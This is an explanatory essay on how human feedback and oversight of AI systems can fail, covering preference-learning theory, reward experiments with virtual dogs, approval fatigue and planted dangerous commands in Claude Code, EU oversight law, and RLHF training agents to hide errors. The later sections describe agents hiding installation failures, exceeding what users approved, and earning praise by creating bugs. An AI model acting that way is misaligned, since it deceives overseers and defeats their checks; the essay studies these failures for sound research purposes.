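Noisy choices therefore reveal more than perfect ones about the strength of a preference. A pharmacist who always picks the better of two leaflets gives the same answer whether the worse one has a misplaced comma or lists a fatal dose. Noise is useful only because, in the formula, people make fewer mistakes when their preference is stronger. Skalse and colleagues stress that this relationship is specific to Boltzmann noise and fails for many other kinds.

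Whitfill and Slocum give good reasons to doubt the formula. Almost everyone would choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with one, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice. Both choices come out near 100%, so the formula treats the two improvements as equally important. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the amounts their labellers named don't follow the bell-like curve that Bradley–Terry implies. That evidence is weaker, because the model describes the noise in choices about one pair, not the spread of values across different pairs.

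The reply can fail if the formula changes even slightly. Suppose the chance of choosing A is A's score divided by the sum of both scores, which is also a version of the Bradley–Terry model. Scores of 100 and 50 on a medical question then give A a 67% chance, and so do scores of 2 and 1 on a question about style, although the first difference is 50 times the second. Zhao and colleagues prove that under this rule, too, training on unlimited comparisons can produce a model far from the best one. To infer how strong a preference is from how often people choose each answer, a developer has to know the right rule in advance, and the choices alone don't reveal it.

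Preference datasets usually contain only one choice per pair, which is too few to show how often people prefer one answer to the other. A reward model can partly make up for this by learning from similar pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) argues that standard training often picks up the strength of preferences this way, much as classifiers can learn sensible probabilities from training examples that have only one label each. But the model would still learn only how often people choose an answer, so the spelling mistake would look as serious as the dangerous advice.

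The last row of the table suggests a different solution, which is to ask the developer, "Would you rather have one of the style improvements for certain, or a 1-in-100 chance of the medical fix?" If the medical fix is worth 100 and the style improvement 0.2, the developer should take the gamble, and should keep taking it until the chance falls to 1 in 500. The answers are still simple choices, but they show how strongly the developer prefers the fix because one of the options is a gamble. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem doesn't rule this out, since it covers only choices between answers to the same request. But the method assumes that people weigh small chances consistently.

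### What a 50/50 split means

The preferences discussed so far have all belonged to one person, but real datasets pool answers from many people and usually ignore who gave which answer. Such data determine the proportion of choices that go to each output. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that fitting a Bradley–Terry model means finding the version of the model closest to those proportions, even if the model is wrong.

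A proportion can have several explanations. Suppose pharmacists compare a formal leaflet with a chatty one, and each leaflet gets exactly half the choices. Every pharmacist might be wavering, and equally likely to choose either leaflet each time. Half of them might always want the formal leaflet and the other half always want the chatty one. Or they might all have no preference and click at random because the interface has no button for that.

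Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't tell these worlds apart. They count an answer as +1 for the formal leaflet, −1 for the chatty one and 0 for no preference, and define three quantities:

- μ is the average answer over everyone.
- τ is persistent disagreement: the variance, from person to person, of each person's own average answer.
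- α is the share of answers that are really "no preference".

If people with no preference pick at random, the formal leaflet gets a share of (1 + μ)/2. The data therefore determine μ. They leave open every combination of τ and α, neither of them negative, that satisfies

$$\alpha\le 1-|\mu|,\qquad \tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

For a 50/50 split, μ is 0, and τ and α can take any values that add up to 1 or less. The three worlds are the corners of that region:

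| World | τ | α | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees with themselves | People abstain if they can |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two settled camps | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| No preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

When people's answers are split, asking each person the same question twice can reveal two opposing camps, because members of a camp give the same answer both times, but it doesn't distinguish people who waver from people who have no preference. Letting people abstain identifies those with no preference, but doesn't distinguish wavering from two camps. A developer needs both methods to tell all three apart.

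Repeating questions also measures mixtures of these worlds. Saravanan and colleagues show that τ is exactly twice the gap between how often two people disagree and how often one person disagrees with themselves. If two pharmacists disagree with each other 50% of the time and one pharmacist disagrees with their own earlier answer 30% of the time, τ is 0.4.

Uneven splits have the same problem. If 70% of choices go to the formal leaflet, every pharmacist might pick it 70% of the time, or 70% might always want it and 30% never. Or only 40% might prefer it, while the other 60% have no preference and split evenly. Only a unanimous result rules out the alternatives.

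Each explanation calls for a different response. If people waver, a developer can average over more labels. If there are two camps, the assistant should probably learn which style each pharmacist wants. If nobody cares, the developer should ask about something else. When two of these explanations would produce the same anonymous data, any method for telling them apart will be wrong at least half the time when one of them is true.

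Both remedies are easy to add, and a developer could repeat questions for only a small sample of people. But the theorem assumes that people answer afresh the second time. If pharmacists remembered their first click and repeated it, wavering would look like a settled opinion. Saravanan and colleagues also tested their estimates only on synthetic data built to match the theory. Even with both remedies, a developer can't tell whether two camps have different values or read the instructions differently, or whether someone who abstains sees a tie or finds the outputs impossible to compare.

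### Why a third option helps

A developer who knows that people fall into settled camps still has to find out what each camp wants. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that this isn't possible in general if each person makes only one choice between two outputs, even with infinitely many people. It becomes possible, under certain conditions, if each person makes one choice among three outputs.

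They assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of an output's features and that choices follow the Boltzmann formula. Suppose half the pharmacists like chattiness and the other half dislike it equally strongly. For any two leaflets, one group is as likely to pick the first as the other group is to pick the second, so every pair splits 50/50, as it would if nobody cared about chattiness.

Now add a third leaflet, so that the choice is between a formal, a medium and a chatty one, with chattiness scores of −1, 0 and 1. If the two camps give chattiness weights of 3 and −3, the formula predicts these shares:

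| Pharmacists | Formal | Medium | Chatty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposite camps | 48% | 5% | 48% |
| Nobody cares | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The difference shows in how often people choose the medium leaflet, because those with strong views in either direction avoid it. Pairwise comparisons can't show this, since the medium leaflet is chosen exactly half the time against either of the others.

Fox and others proved the general result in economics in 2012. It requires that outputs vary enough in their features and that people's preferences don't affect which outputs they see. It also depends on the Boltzmann formula, so it has a weakness in common with the attempt to infer strength from noise.

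Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with simulated people who each had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and who each made a single choice. When people chose between two options, the trained models predicted the opposite groups' preferences with 51.5% and 55% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When people chose among three options, accuracy rose to 58.4% for both groups but fell slightly for the remaining group, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained on plenty of data with the personalities labelled reached 71–77%, so adding a third option closed only part of the gap in accuracy.

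Many varied comparisons from the same person would also reveal that person's preferences. But the more features the reward function has, the more comparisons are needed, and a realistic reward function has a great many features.

People can also disagree about which option is better and differ in how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 60 pharmacists slightly prefer one leaflet and 40 strongly prefer the other. Which leaflet is better on average depends on how much stronger the minority's preference is. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that anonymous preferences can't determine this average.

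### What the theorems don't show

Models trained on comparisons may still succeed despite these results. An impossibility theorem of this kind proves that the method would fail for some set of preferences, but not that it fails for the preferences people actually have. Zhao and colleagues themselves describe comparisons as highly effective for teaching models to follow instructions and behave safely. They expect the most trouble with reasoning, where useful habits often look like wasted effort.

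A reward function that the data don't fully determine can also be good enough for the task. Skalse and colleagues found that for most of the data sources they studied, the remaining ambiguity doesn't change which behaviour is best, as long as the environment stays the same. Error-free comparisons are an exception when actions have uncertain results. An agent may then have to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely disaster, and it can't do that knowing only that the disaster is worse, without knowing how much worse.

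Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much the ambiguity matters for a particular decision. Let R be the set of reward functions that fit the feedback, and L(r, x) the loss from making choice x if r is the true one. The best guarantee anyone can give is

$$\min_{x}\;\max_{r\in R}\;L(r,x)$$

In the three-request example, suppose the developer knows which model won each comparison and that no difference is worth more than 100. Choosing model A could lose up to 200, if the medical fix is worth almost nothing and the two style gains are worth 100 each. Choosing B could lose up to 100. A developer who wants to limit the worst-case loss would therefore choose B, which in fact loses 99.6. But if labellers also give rough strengths, saying that the medical fix is worth at least 1 and each style gain at most 0.3, then A is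 better under every reward function that fits their answers, and choosing it has a worst-case loss of zero.

The theorems also don't show that criticism in words would solve these problems. A pharmacist who writes "this dose is dangerous" shows that the error matters, but the learner still has to work out how many style improvements the error outweighs. Xu and colleagues' guarantee for learning from comments assumes that the comments reveal such differences in importance. A single anonymous comment also doesn't show whether its writer would say the same tomorrow or whether other pharmacists agree. The remedies backed by proofs are asking for amounts, repeating questions, and adding an abstain button or a third option, and a product could use any of them without a text box.

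## How do people behave when a button is all they have?

In experiments, people often don't give the exact judgment they are asked for, although the theorems on yes/no answers and comparisons assume that they do. People who teach a robot press the reward button to suggest its next move, to confirm that a step was right, or to acknowledge an improvement. People who supervise a coding agent approve nearly everything, and in one large test they approved most of the dangerous commands too.

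### Rewards as directions

In the mid-2000s, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal watched people teach a simulated robot a new task with rewards and punishments (*Experiments in socially guided machine learning*). The robot used reinforcement learning, so it treated each reward as a score for what it had just done. The teachers also used rewards to guide the robot, and they changed how they taught as they worked out how it learned.

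Suppose the robot is learning to bake a cake and has just put down a spoon. The teacher wants it to pick up the bowl next and sends a reward as encouragement. The algorithm credits the reward to putting down the spoon, so the robot becomes more likely to put down spoons.

The researchers then gave people a separate way to suggest actions. With this guidance, the robot needed fewer actions and attempts to learn the task, failed less often, and reached its first success sooner. Having the robot look at the objects it was considering helped further. People could then see when it was uncertain, and they gave more guidance at those times and less at others.

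Another change needed no new button. Most teachers gave more rewards than punishments, which suggested that the two weren't simply opposites. In a new version of the software, a punishment also made the robot reverse its last action where it could, for instance by putting down something it had just picked up. The researchers compared the two versions with 97 people who taught the robot over the web:

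| Average per training session | Ordinary learner | Learner with undo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 6.9 | 4.4 | −37% |
| Failures before the first success | 6.4 | 3.9 | −40% |
| Actions before the first success | 209 | 165 | −21% |
| Total actions | 256 | 224 | −12% |

The difference in total actions could be due to chance, but the drop in failures is very unlikely to be. The teachers had the same buttons in both versions, so the gain came entirely from a better guess at what they meant by a punishment.

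### Rewards as "correct"

People who reward a learner might expect it to work for the rewards, as a dog works for biscuits, or to take each reward as a statement that its action was right. Ho, Littman and colleagues (*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, 2015) designed a task to distinguish these two expectations. A virtual dog has to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. Thirty-nine people each saw 24 single moves and responded to each on a scale from an electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5) and praise (+0.5) to treats (+1).

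A learner that collects rewards values an action by everything that can follow it. If f is the feedback at each step and γ, between 0 and 1, says how much later feedback counts, the value of action a in position s is

$$Q(s,a)=f_t+\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma f_{t+1}+\gamma^2 f_{t+2}+\cdots\big]$$

where π is whatever the dog does afterwards.

Suppose the owner praises each step in the right direction or out of the garden, scolds each step into or through the garden, and gives treats at the door. Walking straight to the house takes four steps and earns three praises and the treats, for a total of 2.5. The dog could also walk three steps along the path, turn back through the garden and return to the start. That loop takes six steps and earns four praises and two scoldings, for a total of 1. If training sessions last ten steps and γ is close to 1, the best plan is to do the loop once and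 then go home, for a total of 3.5. If sessions have no limit, the dog does best by never going home.

The participants' real feedback had this flaw. The six-step loop earned an average of +1.20. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), a fuller analysis of the same data, found at least one profitable loop in the feedback of 36 of the 39 people. Yet 35 of them said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all, so they can't have thought that dogs would find such loops unattractive. Many had also praised any step along the path, even one away from the house, so a dog could have kept earning praise by pacing up and down.

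The scale mixed words with physical rewards, and people may use praise to communicate but treats to motivate. Ho and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 80 more people. Half could give only physical responses, from a shock to a biscuit, and half could give only scolding or praise. Feedback from 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group contained profitable loops.

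These dogs made single moves and never learned anything, so the teachers couldn't see the loops in action. In a further experiment, 180 people taught dogs that did respond. Some of the dogs maximised reward. Others tried to infer the behaviour the teacher had in mind, π*, from the history h of moves and feedback:

$$P(\pi^*\mid h)\;\propto\;P(\pi^*)\prod_i P(f_i\mid s_i,a_i,\pi^*)$$

Such a learner treats a reward as evidence that the move matches the intended behaviour, and gains nothing by earning it twice.

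People taught both kinds of dog to stay on the path, but only the dogs that inferred the teacher's intention reliably learned to go into the house. The others kept walking around to earn more praise. The teachers had ten rounds to notice this but didn't cut their rewards in response. They even gave slightly larger rewards to the dogs that planned ahead, which were best able to exploit the rewards. The results were similar when the learner on screen was a child.

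A simulated teacher successfully taught every version of the dog by punishing backward steps and rewarding only arrival, so the buttons weren't the obstacle. Real people don't seem to teach that way, at least without training.

This failure can only happen in a task with several steps. If people rate one finished answer and nothing follows, a learner that tries to collect rewards will behave the same as one that takes a reward to mean "correct". The risk is greater for an agent that gets feedback after every step. In principle, an agent praised for each bug it fixes could get more praise by introducing bugs to fix.

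### Rewards as "better than before"

A press can also depend on what the learner used to do. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, had people train a virtual dog for three rounds. The dog was supposed to take the shortest route to a goal without crossing forbidden cells. Its behaviour in the first two rounds varied between groups, but in the third round every dog took the same acceptable detour. People rated each step from −50 to 50, and this was their average response to the first step of that detour:

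| The dog's earlier behaviour | Average feedback on the same step |
|---|---|
| Bad: straight through the forbidden cells | +9.8 |
| Alright: the detour | −18.3 |
| Good: the shortest permitted route | −10.8 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it when it wasn't. A developer who pooled these ratings without the dogs' histories would see disagreement about the step, even though people may all have agreed on the best route.

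MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function, which compares an action with the learner's usual behaviour:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here Q is the value of taking action a and then behaving as usual, and V is the value of behaving as usual from the start. Suppose the bad route is worth 0, the detour 5 and the best route 10. The detour then has an advantage of 5 for a dog that normally takes the bad route and −5 for one that normally takes the best route.

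The formula correctly predicts the direction of people's feedback but not its size. A dog that always takes the detour gains no advantage from taking it again, so the formula predicts feedback near zero, but people punished this dog at least as much as the one that had got worse. The formula also predicts that praise will fade to nothing once the learner has mastered the task. In the 2015 study by Ho and colleagues, 37 people trained a single dog that improved over several days. Their rewards for correct steps shrank but stayed positive even when the dog was making no mistakes.

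A learner that ignores this habit can abandon a correct behavior just after being rewarded for it. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a real robot with TAMER, an older algorithm that treats each press as an example of the score an action deserves. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They taught it to stay with many quick rewards, and then taught it to drive. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once more for this, it drove forward.

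Suppose the many quick presses gave "stay" a score of 10, while "drive" had a score of 5. The algorithm counts a single press as a score of 1, so it lowers its estimate for "stay" even though the trainer meant "yes, still right". Once that estimate falls below 5, the robot chooses to drive.

Their own algorithm, COACH, makes an action more likely after any reward and less likely after any punishment, so a weak reward can't have this effect. The robot learned five behaviours with it, each in under two minutes. But the only trainer was one of the researchers, so the result shows that the algorithm can benefit from skilled teaching but doesn't show that ordinary users would do as well.

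A press also doesn't show which action it refers to. People take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, and this robot chose a new action every 33 milliseconds, so it could take 6 to 24 more actions before the press arrived. COACH used an assumed delay of six actions.

### Approving commands all day

An approval prompt avoids most of these ambiguities. It names one action that hasn't happened yet, and "yes" lets it run. But a coding agent may ask for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts and that approval fatigue sets in over time.

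Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives newer figures. Users approved 97% of the prompts for individual permissions but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval.

Each decision can carry no more information than the entropy of the answer. That limit is about 0.19 bits for commands, which people reject 3% of the time, and about 0.96 bits for plans, which they reject 39% of the time. One decision about a plan can therefore carry as much information as five decisions about commands.

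However, a low rejection rate alone doesn't prove that people aren't paying attention. A programmer who reads every command carefully will approve 97% of them if 3 in 100 should be rejected. A programmer who never reads them but hits "no" by accident 3 times in 100 will also approve 97%, but those clicks, like the pharmacist's coin flips, carry no information about the commands. Anthropic accepts that most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands.

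A reviewer can approve more than 97% of actions and still be good at spotting danger. Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a model that checks each action and blocks the risky ones. In Anthropic's earlier tests on 10,000 real actions from its staff's sessions, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones.

Other habits are harder to reconcile with careful review. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. In all, 62% had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. These choices also affect the 97%. Remembered approvals remove many routine commands from the count, so the remaining ones should be more likely to deserve rejection, but the count also partly excludes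 the people least willing to review commands.

### Planting a dangerous command

To find out what reviewers miss, researchers have to know which commands are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what looked like an ordinary coding study. The testers knew it was an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. If the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran.

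The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures for where the two disagreed are enough to reconstruct the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had also reviewed everything the classifier allowed, they would have stopped 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, raising the combined detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

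These results also show that a click can carry far less information than the 0.19-bit limit. If 1 command in 100 is dangerous, and a person refuses 13.6% of the dangerous ones and 3% of the rest, each click carries only about 0.0015 bits about whether the command is dangerous. A perfect reviewer's clicks would carry about 0.08 bits each.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's detection rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

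Fatigue also can't be the main explanation for the low total, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They may have arrived with the habit of clicking "yes", or not understood the commands, or not cared what happened to a project that wasn't theirs. Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but they won't help someone who can't tell what a command does.

There are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as the detection rate of programmers in general:

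- The testers worked in an environment set up for the study. People probably look harder at a command that could delete their own work.
- Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. The planted commands may also have resembled what it built the classifier to catch.
- The comparison counts missed dangers but not false alarms. A reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

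But even if programmers caught four times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would miss nearly half. Similarly, in the survey by Wu and colleagues, most developers who reviewed code carefully still often approved some actions without a close look.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work, a model graded the harm, and the percentages describe only flagged sessions.

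In the earlier tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history, or an earlier "yes" to a similar action as a "yes" to this one. A click on "approve" doesn't record how far the approval extends, so any reviewer who relies on past approvals has to guess.

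Willison (2026), in a comment also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant confirmation doesn't make people behave safely. But he notes that the classifier still let through 11% of the planted commands, and he would rather run agents without access to anything they could seriously damage. That approach doesn't depend on anyone's attention, though it limits what the agent can do. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

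### Why people reject more plans than commands

Plans and commands differ in more than their format, and several of the differences would raise the rejection rate for plans even if people read both with equal care. The 39% therefore doesn't show that people review plans about thirteen times as carefully as commands.

A plan usually leaves more room for disagreement than a command. Users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, forgot to mention a requirement, or want a smaller change, and these reasons have little to do with danger. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a better one before the agent has done any work, while refusing a command interrupts work the user has already requested, and the command is often the obvious next step. People who ask for a plan may also be the ones who most want to review it.

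Still, plan review has advantages. Users can compare a plan with what they wanted, which they know better than anyone, whereas judging a shell command takes technical knowledge. A plan also needs only one decision, while the commands that carry it out might need fifty, so fatigue has less time to build up.

But people reviewing a plan can't see a danger that appears only when the agent carries it out, such as a command that deletes the wrong folder. The leaflet plan had the same limit, because it contained no dose. The planted-command test doesn't show whether people would do better with plans, because the vendor changed only permission prompts. A fair comparison would plant the same fault, such as deleting the production database, in a plan and in a command, and count how many people notice it in each. Until then, the evidence supports using plan review to find out whether the agent has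 understood the task, but not to replace checks on individual actions.

### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act includes a rule on human oversight, Article 14, for AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. These include many systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An ordinary coding agent probably isn't one of them. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14* (2026), providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

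- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar

A "reject" button and a "stop" button could do much to meet the last two requirements. The others depend on what the screen shows, what the person knows and how much time they have.

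When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must also confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Two inattentive reviewers would still miss most errors. If each caught 13.6% of errors independently, together they would catch about 25%, and fewer if they tended to miss the same ones.

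Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed it. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

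Legal researchers doubt that awareness of automation bias will be enough to prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act focuses on companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A hospital or bank that gives one employee 400 cases a day to confirm encourages automation bias, even if the provider's manual explains the risk well.

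It is also unclear how a regulator would check whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it an open problem to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system well enough. An approval log wouldn't show whether oversight works, since an attentive reviewer and an inattentive one can have the same approval rate. Planting known errors among the cases, as Anthropic did with commands, would at least measure how many a reviewer catches.

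## What can a button correct when the person sees less than the AI?

A person may fail to correct a fault because the interface gives them no way to describe it, or because they don't know it is there. A text box helps only in the first case. People can miss a fault because it is hard to spot or because nothing on the screen shows it.

### Close in value or hard to tell apart

Suppose annotators compare two leaflets and split almost evenly. A reward model that uses the Bradley–Terry formula will treat the leaflets as almost equally good. But annotators would also split evenly if one leaflet gave a dangerous dose and hardly anyone noticed.

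Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, covers both cases with one formula, which gives the log odds that a person chooses output A over output B:

$$\log\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)}=\eta+\beta\,(R_A-R_B)$$

Log odds of 0 mean a 50/50 split, and positive log odds mean that people tend to choose A. R is the value a person would give an output after taking in everything relevant. The attention multiplier β measures how strongly the difference in value between the two outputs affects the choice. The default η covers habits unrelated to that difference, such as picking the answer on the left. The Bradley–Terry formula is the special case where η is 0 and β is 1 for every pair.

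Suppose two leaflets differ only in a comma, worth 0.1, and people give the difference their full attention (β = 1). Two other leaflets differ in a dose, worth 10, but the number is so easy to miss that β is only 0.01. With no default, the log odds of choosing the better leaflet are 0.1 in both cases, so about 52.5% of people choose it. Collecting more labels would make that percentage more precise but wouldn't show whether the difference is minor or just easy to miss.

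Xing proves that choices alone are generally not enough to tell value, attention and defaults apart. If defaults can differ from pair to pair, any set of values fits the data. This adds to the ambiguities that remain even when people are fully attentive. Xing's formula is a working model based on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only as far as it is worth the effort, but it isn't completely derived from that theory.

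### Every majority right, the ranking wrong

Uneven attention can also make a reward model rank outputs in the wrong order. In Xing's example, three outputs A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. Here it is with three leaflets and specific numbers:

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log odds | People who choose the better leaflet | What the fitted model predicts |
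|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

This might happen if A and C give the dose within a paragraph while B puts it in a box, and the box prompts people to check the dose in C. Most people choose the better leaflet in every pair, yet the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. A policy trained on these scores would learn to write leaflets like B.

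The model goes wrong because it has to give each leaflet a single score. B beats C by a wide margin and A beats C by a narrow one, which suggests that B is better than A. A beats B when the two are compared directly, but by too little to outweigh this. More data wouldn't help, because the percentages in the table are what unlimited data would show.

If attention were the same for every pair, the ranking would be correct, since all the scores would shrink or grow together. Developers can test for uneven attention by adding up the log odds around a loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Under any set of scores, the sum must be zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. Here the sum is 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2.

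Passing this test doesn't prove that the scores are right. If people consistently favour short answers, the log odds can add up to zero around every loop even though the scores include a bonus for brevity.

### Half the attention, four times the labels

When log odds are small, the chance of choosing the better output is about 50% plus a quarter of the log odds. With a true difference of 1, attention of 0.2 gives about 55% and attention of 0.1 gives about 52.5%, so halving attention halves the margin above 50%.

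The random error in a percentage shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Detecting a lead half as large means halving the error, which takes four times as many labels. In this example, a majority vote needs about 270 labels to be right 95% of the time at the higher level of attention and about 1,080 at the lower one. At zero attention, no number of labels is enough. Xing proves that no method of analysing the labels avoids this growth in the number needed as attention falls.

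Making a difference easier to see can therefore take less effort than collecting more labels. If highlighting the doses in both leaflets raised attention from 0.1 to 0.4, each label would be about as informative as sixteen of the old ones.

### Evidence from votes and eye movements

Xing applied the loop test to votes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Xing removed ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes, which left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log odds unexplained. Sampling noise alone would leave 2.5% unexplained on average, and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty.

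The votes therefore don't fit a single score per model, but the misfit is tiny, at about 0.003 bits per vote. It may also have nothing to do with attention, since the data pool many visitors and kinds of question, and a mixture of tastes can produce the same pattern. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the misfit fell just short of statistical significance.

The second dataset shows differences in attention more directly. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. Researchers set the angles, so they knew the true difference, and they recorded response times and eye movements. The effect of a given difference on people's choices varied sixfold from person to person. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was better but only 0.0001 bits about how much better it was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about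 the size of the difference, since people took an average of 2.2 seconds over ties and 1.4 seconds over the largest differences.

People also tended to choose the bar they looked at longer. An extra second of looking at a bar was associated with about the same increase in the log odds of choosing it as one step in quality. But people may look longer at a bar because they have already started to favour it.

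Xing suggests that annotation platforms record response times to help distinguish close pairs from hard ones. Response times may help less with faults nobody suspects. The people judging the bars knew what to look for, but a pharmacist who never thinks to check the dose may choose quickly and confidently.

### When the fault isn't on the screen

The pharmacist could find the 8 in the leaflet by paying more attention. But an agent often works out of sight, and then even a careful person has to guess part of what it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF, the standard training procedure, teaches an AI in that situation.

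In their model, the agent does s, and the person sees only o(s), such as a log file. The person then forms a belief B about what happened and prefers whichever log suggests the better outcome. If G is the true value of what the agent did, its apparent value is

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid o(s))\,G(s')$$

The apparent value is the average value of everything that might have happened, weighted by how likely the person thinks each possibility is. Standard RLHF assumes that people see everything, so with unlimited comparisons the reward model learns the apparent value and the policy maximises it.

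One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of installations fail. A success is worth 6, a failure with an error message −2, and a hidden failure −6, because it causes trouble later. Skipping the installation is worth 0. If the log shows nothing, the person can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure.

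| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value if the person thinks silence means a hidden failure 10% of the time | Apparent value at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 | −3 |

Training favours an AI that hides its errors if the person giving feedback is trusting, and one that shows them if the person is more suspicious. Either person could give perfectly consistent feedback.

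Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another of their examples, a successful installation normally prints no message, but the agent can print a long log, which the person would rather not read. If the person assumes that silence means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to print the log every time.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained policy with the truly best one:

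- *Deceptive inflation*: the person overestimates the trained policy by more, on average, and it looks better than the best policy.
- *Overjustification*: the person underestimates the trained policy by less, on average, but it is truly worse than the best policy.

They prove that if RLHF settles on a policy that is worse than the best one but rates it higher, the policy must show at least one of these failures. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the person sees. A policy's apparent value is its true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so a worse policy can look better only if the person overestimates it more or underestimates it less. The theorem also holds for DPO, which skips the reward model.

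These failures depend on mistaken beliefs. Lang and colleagues point out that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaves would give correct feedback on average, even without seeing anything. Real people don't know this, and training keeps changing the agent's behaviour.

### Correcting for what people can't see

A developer who knew what people believed about an AI's behaviour could try to account for those beliefs when interpreting their feedback. Lang and Forré (2025) develop this idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, treating feedback as a judgement of the behaviour people think they saw. If a person approves when a robot hand only seems to grasp a ball, the learner should treat this as approval of grasping, not of placing the hand in front of the ball.

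But even a perfect model of people's beliefs may not be enough to infer their values. In the installation example, the trusting person values a silent log at −0.6. That fits the true values of −6 for a hidden failure and 0 for skipping, but it also fits +3 and −1 respectively, which would make hiding errors the best policy. The person never judges a hidden failure on its own, so their feedback can't show which pair of values is correct.

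Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four small simulations where standard RLHF had failed. The correction found the best policy in three of them, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck because the feedback hadn't fully determined the answer. The learner also knew the simulated person's beliefs exactly, and nobody knows a real person's beliefs that well.

### Do trained models exploit what people miss?

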